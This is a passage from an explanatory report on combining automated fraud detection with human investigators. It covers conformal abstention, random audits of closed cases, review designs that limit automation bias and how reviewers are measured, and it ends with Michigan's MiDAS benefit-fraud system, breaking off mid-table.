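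That guarantee holds only if analysts have unlimited time. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of judging a hard case correctly and a 97% chance with an easy one, while Ben's chances are 60% and 95%. If each case is assigned separately, Ana gets both. But if each analyst has time for only one, Ana should take the hard case and Ben the easy one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) makes this point about fraud teams and criticises existing methods for ignoring it. Limits on workload must also apply over short periods, because a workload that balances over a month can still be impossible on a given day. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing such methods, therefore sets limits for each batch of cases and lets some analysts be absent.

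Alves and colleagues built a system that assigns a whole batch of cases at once while keeping within each analyst's limit. They tested it on alerts from a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts whose mistakes depended on the details of each application. In one typical scenario, with a missed fraud counted as 1, mistakes added up to 4.58 per 100 alerts if the classifier decided everything and 4.0 if the system assigned cases at random. An earlier deferral method reduced the total to 3.63, and the new method reduced it to 3.4. Across six scenarios, Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4%. Their method was significantly better than the alternatives in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive.

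The gain is modest and might not appear with real analysts. In the scenarios that penalised false alarms least, the system's estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. The experiment also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, so it cannot show how many cases an organisation could safely automate. Past decisions show how well analysts judged records they had gathered themselves, but analysts may do worse when an investigation agent gives them a finished file that already proposes a verdict.

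Such a system can also make the best analyst look like the worst, because it assigns that person the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some cases at random, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining.

### Letting the system abstain

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee about errors to any model that produces scores. It outputs a set of possible answers, and the system can abstain when the set doesn't contain exactly one.

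Suppose an organisation has 99 past frauds and 99 past honest cases that the model did not train on, and will accept a 10% error rate for each kind. It sorts the frauds from the highest fraud score to the lowest and takes the 90th score, say 0.20. A new case keeps the label "fraud" if it scores at least 0.20. The organisation then sorts the honest cases from lowest to highest and takes the 90th score, say 0.30. A new case keeps the label "honest" if it scores at most 0.30. The system can close cases below 0.20, which keep only the label "honest", and treat those above 0.30 as fraud. Cases from 0.20 to 0.30 keep both labels and go to a person. With a different model, the fraud cutoff might be higher than the honest cutoff, leaving some cases between them with neither label. Singh and colleagues send those to a person too.

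The 90th position comes from a general formula, which *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (2026) gives for a single group of *n* past cases. For an error rate α, the cutoff is at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the case that fits its true label best. A new case then keeps its true label with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the model works, but it requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Fraudsters who change their methods break this assumption.

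A system needs a separate cutoff for fraud. In one of the 15 datasets that Singh and colleagues tested, 0.17% of card payments were fraudulent, so a system with a single cutoff could get every fraud wrong and still be right about 90% of all payments. In some datasets, single cutoffs kept the true label for less than 1% of cases in the rare class. Separate cutoffs raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points across the datasets.

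Accusing people automatically is unsafe even with separate cutoffs. Among 100,000 payments with 170 frauds, a 10% error rate for honest payments allows the system to label up to 9,983 honest payments only as fraud. At least 98% of the people it accused would then be innocent. The guarantee limits how often the system is wrong about honest people, but an investigator needs to know how often an accusation is wrong. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) describes the same problem for ordinary significance tests, where most investigations become false accusations when nearly everyone is innocent. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the relationship between such guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky".

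A related method, conformal risk control, limits the error rate among the cases that the system decides by itself, which is closer to what an organisation wants. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that it has an unavoidable price. If a model is wrong in a share μ of all cases and the target is α, the system must abstain in at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

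of them. Sharma's agent was wrong in 35% of its uncertain cases, so a 10% target would require sending at least 28% of them to people. The true figure would be higher unless the agent's confidence ranked its mistakes perfectly. The open-weight models that Kotte tested reported average confidence of 74 to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3 to 80% depending on the dataset. When Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 trials. Those models are small and old by current standards, but a better model would not make last year's frauds resemble this year's.

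The usual summary figures can also hide how much work remains for people. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) used separate cutoffs on synthetic bank transfers and came close to its 90% target, with an average of about one label per case. But cases with two labels can offset cases with none in that average, and a person must examine both kinds.

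### Unequal chances of review

A rule that sends uncertain cases to people can affect some groups more than others even if it doesn't mention anyone's background, because models tend to be less certain about groups they have less data on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this through a hypothetical case in consumer lending. Applicants from groups that lenders once excluded may have incomplete credit histories, so the model is unsure about them more often. They then wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get than equally creditworthy applicants with longer histories. In fraud detection, people who recently moved to a country are in a similar position because they have little account history there.

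Abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) tested models on five image and language datasets and let them skip the cases they were least sure of. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but gaps between groups often grew, and for some groups accuracy fell. This can happen when a model relies on a misleading pattern and is confidently wrong about the people who don't fit it, because it then skips the cases it would have got right and keeps the mistakes.

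Whether extra review harms a group depends on what would have happened without it. A review delays a customer whose case the system would have closed at once, and may freeze their refund, but it gives a customer whom the system would have accused a chance to be cleared. An organisation therefore has to compare groups on several measures, including the share of cases reviewed, the waiting time, and the errors in both reviewed and automated cases. A conformal guarantee does not replace this comparison. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses conformal methods to decide when a group of language models should pass a question to a person, warns that the method does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups.

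Sargeant and colleagues also compare two ways to present an uncertain case. The system can withhold its prediction from the reviewer, or show it with a warning. They consider the warning easier to defend under UK discrimination law, but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

### Why closed cases need random checks

If people review only the cases that the system sends them, nobody learns how many of the cases it closed were fraud. Saketos and colleagues show that a few lucky early results can make a model look reliable on a certain kind of case, so the system stops sending that kind to experts and never receives the answers that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm assumes the worst plausible accuracy for any confidence level on which it has little evidence, so it keeps sending those cases to experts until it has more.

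Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no procedure can put a useful limit on how much a filter missed by using only the items that passed it. Someone therefore has to examine a random sample of the cases the filter excluded, not just more of the flagged ones.

If investigators examine 300 randomly chosen closed cases and find no fraud, they can be 95% confident that the rate of missed fraud is at most about 1%. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of finding no fraud would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. For a sample of *n* cases with no fraud, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. Finding one fraud among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Among 100,000 closed cases, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 missed frauds.

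The calculation assumes that investigators recognise every fraud in the sample. If they recognise only 60%, the limit after a clean sample is about 1.7%. Even at a low rate, missed frauds can be a large share of the total. If the organisation caught 500 frauds in the same period and missed 1,000, it found only a third of them.

Small groups need samples of their own. If 2% of customers belong to a particular minority, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding no error among six cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

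The illustrative team would need five weeks to check 300 closed files at five hours each. Low-risk alerts take less time to check. At 15 minutes each, the same sample would take 75 hours, a quarter of the team's week. To show that the system had missed fewer than 100 frauds in 100,000 cases, the team would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no fraud in any of them.

Deng studied how much auditing an organisation should do before it lets a system act alone. In this framework, random audits provide a statistical upper bound on the error rate, to which Deng adds an allowance for how much the rate may have changed since those audits. The system may act alone on cases in a range of scores only if the total stays below a chosen limit. Deng proves that some assumption about change in the error rate is unavoidable, because audits of past cases alone cannot guarantee anything about current ones.

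On one day of the online payments test, the system approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments. It could do so because earlier audits had found 85 frauds among 6,643 low-scoring payments, which put the upper bound on the fraud rate at 1.906%, below the 2% limit. Analysts decided the other 490 payments and audited 308 of those approved, so they handled about a quarter of the total. According to the dataset's labels, 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) were frauds. Deng had set the allowance for change to zero. Raising it to 2.5% of the limit per day reduced the average share of payments that the system could automate from 84% to 5%.

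Auditing more payments can either reduce or increase the share of work left to people. On the same data, auditing 5% of payments left people with 27.0% of the work, because the evidence justified less automation. Auditing 10% reduced their share to 23.2%, and auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. Deng simulated the audits with labels already in the datasets, so these figures don't account for reviewers' mistakes or the time each case takes.

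### Closing a case and accusing a person

Deng's audits supported automatic approval in all three main datasets, but automatic blocking in only one, the cryptocurrency transactions. For approval, at most 2% of the approved transactions could be fraudulent (0.1% for the European cards). For blocking, at most 5% of the blocked transactions could be honest.

One would expect this difference when fraud is rare. If 1% of alerts are frauds, a system that closed every alert without reading anything would be right 99% of the time. For 95% of its accusations to be right, a system has to move the odds from 99 to 1 against fraud to 19 to 1 in favour. The evidence in a typical accusation would have to be about 1,900 times as likely if the person were guilty as if they were innocent.

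Mistakes are also easier to discover after the system closes a case than after it declines a purchase. A random audit or a victim's complaint can reveal a fraud that the system let through. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that when a system declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Unless the customer protests, a wrong refusal looks the same in the records as a correct one, and a model trained on those records may repeat the mistake.

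These are good reasons to let software close low-risk alerts, provided that people audit a random sample. But closing a case can also harm a customer. If a customer reports that a scammer took their savings, closing the case may mean refusing to refund them, and that should be treated as an adverse decision. Fraudsters can also learn which payments never attract attention, so the random sample should include every kind of case. Torres and colleagues note that regulators increasingly expect banks to be able to trace closures as well as escalations.

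Speed is the best argument for automatic action against a customer. An instant payment can be unrecoverable by the time an investigator opens the file, so a bank that waits for a person will lose money that software could have saved. This justifies a temporary hold, but not a finding of fraud or a closed account. A hold can still do serious harm if the review queue is long and the customer needed the money for rent. The bank can limit that harm by making the hold expire after a fixed time unless an investigator confirms it. This also puts the risk of a long queue on the bank, which decides how many investigators to employ.

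## Designing the review so that the investigator forms a judgement

An investigator who opens a finished case file can approve the proposed verdict in seconds, and the approval will look the same in the records as one that followed an afternoon of checking. The value of the review depends on how many of the agent's errors the investigator catches and how many correct verdicts they overturn.

Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer catches 30% of those errors but also overturns 2% of the correct verdicts. Of 1,000 verdicts, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 and spoils 18 of the 900, which leaves 88 errors. All that reviewing has reduced the error rate from 10% to 8.8%. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *r* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct verdicts the reviewer overturns, the error rate after review is

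$$e(1-r)+(1-e)f$$

Review reduces errors only if *er* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In the example, the reviewer has to catch 18% of the agent's errors just to keep the error rate from rising. If a better agent is wrong in only 2% of cases and the reviewer performs as before, review raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.4%, because there are so few errors to catch that the reviewer overturns more correct verdicts than wrong ones. The formula treats a wrong accusation and a missed fraud as equally bad, so an organisation should also calculate it for each separately.

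### Accepting too much and accepting too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to over-reliance and can also make people miss a problem that the system didn't flag. For example, an investigator might approve a mistaken accusation, or never ask about an account that the agent failed to search.

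*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes how this happens in government anti-fraud work. Examiners may over-rely on a risk score or favour fraud patterns they already know. Ugale, who directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a US non-profit, regards these tendencies as predictable when people decide under pressure, rather than as failures of judgement. An examiner who has seen many split invoices, for example, may accept a weak accusation of splitting and later reject a correct verdict about an unfamiliar scheme.

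Wrong advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

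Other radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave AI predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that this was partly why the predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. Investigators could easily do the same with an agent's findings. If an agent and an investigator have both read the same misleading invoice, they may agree without either confirming the other.

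The same people can rely on AI too much in some ways and distrust it too much in others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), fact-checkers gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but made less effort when the AI seemed confident. Telling reviewers to trust the agent less would therefore not solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, concluded that training can reduce automation bias, but that this doesn't automatically reduce unwarranted distrust.

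An agent's wrong accusations may be especially hard to correct. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a pupil's exercise with a clearly wrong mark of 5 out of 10. They also had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the right mark. When the work deserved 8, teachers' own marks were further from the right one if the 5 was attributed to an AI rather than a colleague. The difference was 22% in the paper's regression but only about 14% in the raw averages. When the work deserved 2, the attribution made no significant difference. If investigators behave like the teachers, they will correct an agent's wrong accusation less readily than a colleague's.

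There is also evidence that professionals use such advice well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid members of the public to judge matters they knew little about. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 participants or cases in which child protection workers used an algorithm's predictions to decide which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the workers did not follow the predictions mechanically.

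### Why a finished file is easy to accept

Time pressure makes over-reliance worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who were short of time did not adopt wrong AI advice more often, but when they did adopt it, they moved further towards it. A long queue puts investigators under similar pressure.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to corroborate. A file that cites 200 documents is hard to corroborate even if every link works.

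Polished prose probably contributes too, because it makes the work look complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that people who get fluent help from a language model feel they understand a subject well but learn the least. An investigator could likewise finish a well-written case file feeling well informed but unable to say which records support it.

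### Showing the evidence before the verdict

The simplest change is to reveal the proposed verdict only after the investigator has read the records. An investigator who already knows the verdict may read each record as support for it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of helping people answer 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. People who saw the model's top answers became much more accurate on the 46 but no better on the 76, and they adopted wrong answers more often than not. Others answered smaller questions that made up the main one, without seeing the model's answers, and their results did not show this imbalance between the two groups of questions. For the four invoices just under the approval limit, the investigator could answer whether the invoices name the same site and whether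 each has a purchase order before the screen shows the word "fraud".

The agent can also describe what it found without recommending an action. An older experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. A biased AI's recommendations led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI gave only a flag describing the situation, their decisions remained unbiased. In fraud work, the agent could report "four invoices within $250 of the limit" instead of recommending "escalate".

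When the verdict is hidden, the case takes investigators longer to read, and the agent can still influence them through the records it selects. An investigator who receives twelve suspicious payments and no ordinary ones can guess the verdict. The records on the first screen should therefore include any evidence the agent found for an innocent explanation.

### Recording the investigator's view first

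A stricter version requires investigators to enter their own verdict before they can see the agent's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people stop and think. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that, for single decisions, such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an assessment presented as an AI's, which contradicted the statements in one of the three cases. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged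 after seeing it.

Most of the benefit disappeared once they saw the wrong assessment. When they could confirm or change it, 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, against 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Judging first was also a disadvantage in the two cases where the AI was right. Only 35.1% of people who had not yet seen its assessments judged both cases correctly, against 63.2% of those who had.

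A newer trial found no overall benefit from judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%, those who wrote down their own assessment first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but doctors who saw the AI's view first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, also not a significant difference.

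The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group of doctors, so following it was usually a good idea. Agudo and colleagues concentrated on cases where following the AI was a mistake. An organisation that reviews verdicts to catch the agent's errors needs people who do well in those cases, and should accept a small loss of speed and perhaps some loss of accuracy in other cases.

Both experiments also suggest that the software should permanently save the investigator's first answer and send any disagreement with the agent to a colleague, because people abandon correct judgements after seeing wrong advice. The agent must finish its verdict before it receives the investigator's answer. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, but it often drew on the doctor's answers.

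Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. The designs did worst among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### The case for and against

The tool could help the investigator test a verdict instead of proposing one. Miller set out this approach, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person chooses a hypothesis, and the tool supplies evidence for and against it, or evidence that favours it over another. For example, an investigator could ask what evidence supports the view that four invoices are for one job that was split, and what evidence supports the view that they are for four small jobs. Fraud examiners already work in a similar way.

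Early experiments with this approach had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people decided more accurately than with recommendations and relied on the AI less, although they rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions and little use of the evidence, which suggests that giving people both sides of a case does not ensure that they read them.

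A later approach is to ask reviewers a question that makes them examine the argument. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task together with its draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so an organisation that chose its review screens by staff preference could choose the less effective one.

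The question is easy to adapt to fraud investigation, although accusing a supplier is very different from reviewing a writing plan. Before approving a verdict, the investigator could answer "What must be true for this verdict to be right?" For the four invoices, the answer might be that all four were for one job and that no purchase orders exist outside the database the agent searched. The investigator can then check both assumptions.

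An agent could also write the strongest argument against its own verdict, as the Adversary does in the security system by Tsegai and colleagues. The Adversary sends its objections to another model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an investigator would benefit from reading them. The agent's argument should cite specific records. A generic warning that "there may be an innocent explanation" applies to every file, and investigators will soon learn to skip it.

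### Opening the sources

Explanations help most when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which used shortest-route puzzles and corrections of short texts, withholding part of an explanation to make people think harder reduced over-reliance, but less than giving the full explanation did. This is another reason to give investigators the complete file.

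The software can also require investigators to open certain records before they decide. If the agent has misread one of 200 documents, an investigator who opens five at random takes 15 minutes and has only a 2.5% chance of finding it. Most of the five should instead be the records that the verdict depends on most, which an organisation can identify by removing records and running the case again. One or two should still be random, because the agent may be wrong about which records matter.

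Opening a record exposes some mistakes better than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the source table on the same screen. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counted. A fraud investigator who opens every invoice will probably notice a wrong amount, but may still accept the agent's misreading of the purchasing policy.

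*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality or strengthen a reviewer's attachment to a mistaken first view. Software can record that someone opened a page but not that they read it. A short factual question, such as what date is on the lease, would give better evidence of reading, although it takes time to write and would annoy people who had read the page properly.

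### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems ask investigators to explain why they overrode a verdict but not why they accepted it, so accepting it takes less work. Beck and colleagues tested a similar imbalance. When people had to supply the correct figure after marking one as wrong, they marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. They also made fewer mistaken corrections, so overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

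An organisation might consider that an acceptable trade-off for emissions data. In a review of accusations, each error that people let through is an accusation against an innocent person, so the form should ask for equal work whichever decision the investigator makes. One sentence naming the record that most supports the decision and another naming the record that most counts against it would be enough. If this takes three minutes per file, 60 files a week take three hours, or 1% of the 300 hours available to the ten-person team in the earlier example.

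Written reasons are worth little if investigators can copy them from the agent. The form should block pasting from the agent's rationale. A supervisor should also occasionally compare the reasons on different files, because nobody learns anything from reasons that are nearly the same in thirty approvals.

### A second reader

For the most serious outcomes, such as closing an account or referring someone for prosecution, two people can review the case separately. If either can stop the case and their errors are independent, two reviewers who each catch 30% of wrong accusations and mistakenly stop 2% of correct ones would together catch 51% of the wrong accusations and stop about 4% of the correct ones.

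That calculation holds only if the two investigators judge the case independently. If both read the same summary, both will miss the lease that it omits, and the second will be reluctant to contradict a colleague who has already signed. The second investigator should therefore start from the original records and not see the first's decision. Working without the agent need not put the second investigator at a disadvantage. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. People with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it.

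A second complete reading for each of the team's ten weekly accusations would take another 100 of the 300 hours. Most organisations will have to limit second readings to the few outcomes that are hardest to reverse.

### Measuring reviewers with planted files

An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding case files with known faults to the ordinary queue. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56 to 81%. Halving the width of that interval takes about 200 files in total.

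Results for individuals are much less precise. If ten investigators each receive five of the files and one investigator catches four, that person's true rate could be anywhere from 38 to 96%. The test can show whether the review process works, but a manager should not use it to rank staff.

The faults in the planted files must vary, because files whose only fault is a wrong amount would test only how well reviewers compare numbers. Others should omit a document, cite another supplier's record, present an inference as a fact or clear a fraud for a weak reason. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted files, but not which ones. The planted files should use invented people or altered copies of closed cases, and the software must remove them before anyone freezes an account or sends a letter.

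The organisation also needs to know how often reviewers overturn correct verdicts, which is harder to measure because it should happen rarely. If reviewers overturn one of 50 correct verdicts, the rate is 2%, with a confidence interval of about 0.4 to 10.5%. In the example at the start of this section, review does more harm than good if that rate exceeds 3.3%, so 50 files are too few to decide whether to have the review at all. If reviewers continued to overturn 2% of correct verdicts, it would take about 1,000 such files to show that the true rate is below 3.3%. Most of these can come from ordinary cases in which later evidence confirms what happened.

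### What override rates and review times can show

The override rate, the share of proposed verdicts that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject verdicts to judge whether human oversight of a benefit system is real or nominal. A very low rate is a good reason to investigate, but very different reviews can produce the same rate, as these three invented examples with 1,000 verdicts show.

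| Situation | Agent's errors | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, excellent reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Good agent, confused reviewers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures may well reflect excessive deference. But we can't tell from the 18% how many labels the officials should have changed, because a prisoner can be high-risk without being certain to reoffend.

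A record of the investigator's first view makes the override rate more informative. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the investigator and the agent agreed from the start, the final decision doesn't show whether the investigator relied on the agent. The organisation can instead use cases where they disagreed and the truth later became known, and count how often investigators gave up a correct view for the agent's wrong one and how often they kept a wrong view when the agent was right.

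Review time is useful mainly for detecting reviews that were impossibly fast, such as 200 documents checked in two minutes. A long review may only mean that the investigator was confused or answering the phone. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent almost the same time on correct and incorrect figures (55 and 54 seconds).

### Changes over time

Reviewers may behave differently after six months with an agent than in the first week. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects.

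Suppose investigators who have never used the agent decide 70% of cases correctly. On their first day with it, they decide 78% correctly, so the immediate effect is a gain of 8 points. After six months of use, they decide 72% correctly. The habituation effect is a loss of 6 points, and the global effect, compared with never having had the agent, is a gain of 2 points. If the experienced users then lose access and decide 64% correctly, the skilling effect is a loss of 6 points compared with colleagues who never used it.

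A one-week pilot would show only the 8-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly assigning some people to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. They designed this for tools that stay the same during the trial. If a supplier updates its agent every month, it is harder to tell whether a change in results came from the people or the software.

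### Authority to disagree

A well-designed screen achieves little if disagreeing with the agent harms an investigator's career. Organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative can encourage over-reliance by signalling that oversight is unnecessary, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A manager can send this signal without saying it, for example by requiring a supervisor's signature for overrides but not approvals, or by setting a daily target that leaves no time to open the records.

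Investigators need the power to reject the agent's verdict, obtain the original documents, order another search, contact the customer and leave a case open when the evidence is inadequate. None of these should count against them if they gave an honest reason, even if the agent turns out to have been right. An organisation that investigates every mistaken override but no mistaken approvals will teach its staff to approve the agent's verdicts. It should examine samples of both and exclude time spent on difficult files when it measures staff against targets.

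Paying for accuracy may not be enough. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, and the task's difficulty may have limited participants more than their motivation did.

The choice of reviewers appears to matter more. In the same experiment, AI sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they let fewer errors through, although they also changed more correct figures. Goulas and colleagues found the most deference among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. Organisations often choose such people to try out new tools. A pilot staffed by volunteers may therefore overstate how readily the rest of the team would accept the agent's verdicts, and it will tend to miss errors that a sceptic would report.

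The way an organisation describes the agent's record can help too. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that stressing the risk of error reduced the AI's influence more than giving the same information as an accuracy rate. "Wrong in 10 of the last 100 cases" is therefore a better label than "90% accurate".

### Keeping the skill to investigate

Investigators learn what a normal file looks like by collecting hundreds of them. Someone who has only reviewed an agent's files may not notice that a bank statement is missing, because they have never had to request one. Rozario, an audit researcher, told Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois business school, that generative AI could become a crutch and let people bypass steps critical to their careers. The mammogram experiment gives this worry some support, since the most experienced radiologists were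 best at resisting wrong suggestions. If junior investigators never get that experience, the organisation will eventually run out of people who can recognise the agent's errors.

People may also learn the agent's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI made the same errors later, when they worked without it. The participants classified images in an invented medical task, so the study can't show how long such a habit would last among professionals.

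The usual reply is that investigators can spend the time they save on harder cases. In a podcast by Inscribe, which sells fraud-detection software, Frank McKenna argued that AI will let fraud teams cover more cases and more complex ones, and so increase the demand for skilled analysts. This forecast is plausible, especially as AI also makes forgery cheaper, but it depends on managers using the saved hours for difficult investigations instead of a larger queue or a smaller team. It is also unclear where new analysts will learn to handle difficult cases if the agent takes all the simple ones.

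One remedy is for every investigator to work some cases without the agent, starting from the alert. If each of the ten investigators does one such ten-hour case a month, this uses 100 of the team's roughly 1,300 monthly hours. The agent can investigate the same cases separately, and comparing the two files will show which records each missed.

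## Benefit-fraud systems in which human review failed

Governments automated decisions about benefit fraud years before language models were capable of reading a claimant's letter. Courts, auditors and parliamentary inquiries later examined several of these systems, so we know far more about how their oversight failed than about oversight of investigation agents. The systems were much simpler than agents and could not look for further evidence or write a rationale. Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules, Australia's Robodebt depended on an averaging formula, and the Dutch tax authority and the city of Amsterdam used models that scored applicants for risk.

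### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared the wages employers reported with what people declared when claiming unemployment benefit. Five claimants sued, and in a 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described what happened when employers' and claimants' figures did not match.

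MiDAS first sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One yes-or-no question, quoted in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same case, asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the agency treated their silence as deliberate fraud under its rules. Certain answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to establish intent, which distinguishes fraud from error.

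The agency then sent claimants two notices with the same title and form number. It explained in one why it thought it had overpaid them, but it did not explain in either why it believed they had acted deliberately. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If claimants did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded payment and could then take the money from their tax refunds and wages.

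Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties because she had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire to a former address, then collected almost $6,000 from her. Mendyk said she had reported the wrong wages by mistake, but she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy.

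The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later reviewed all unappealed findings since October 2013 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
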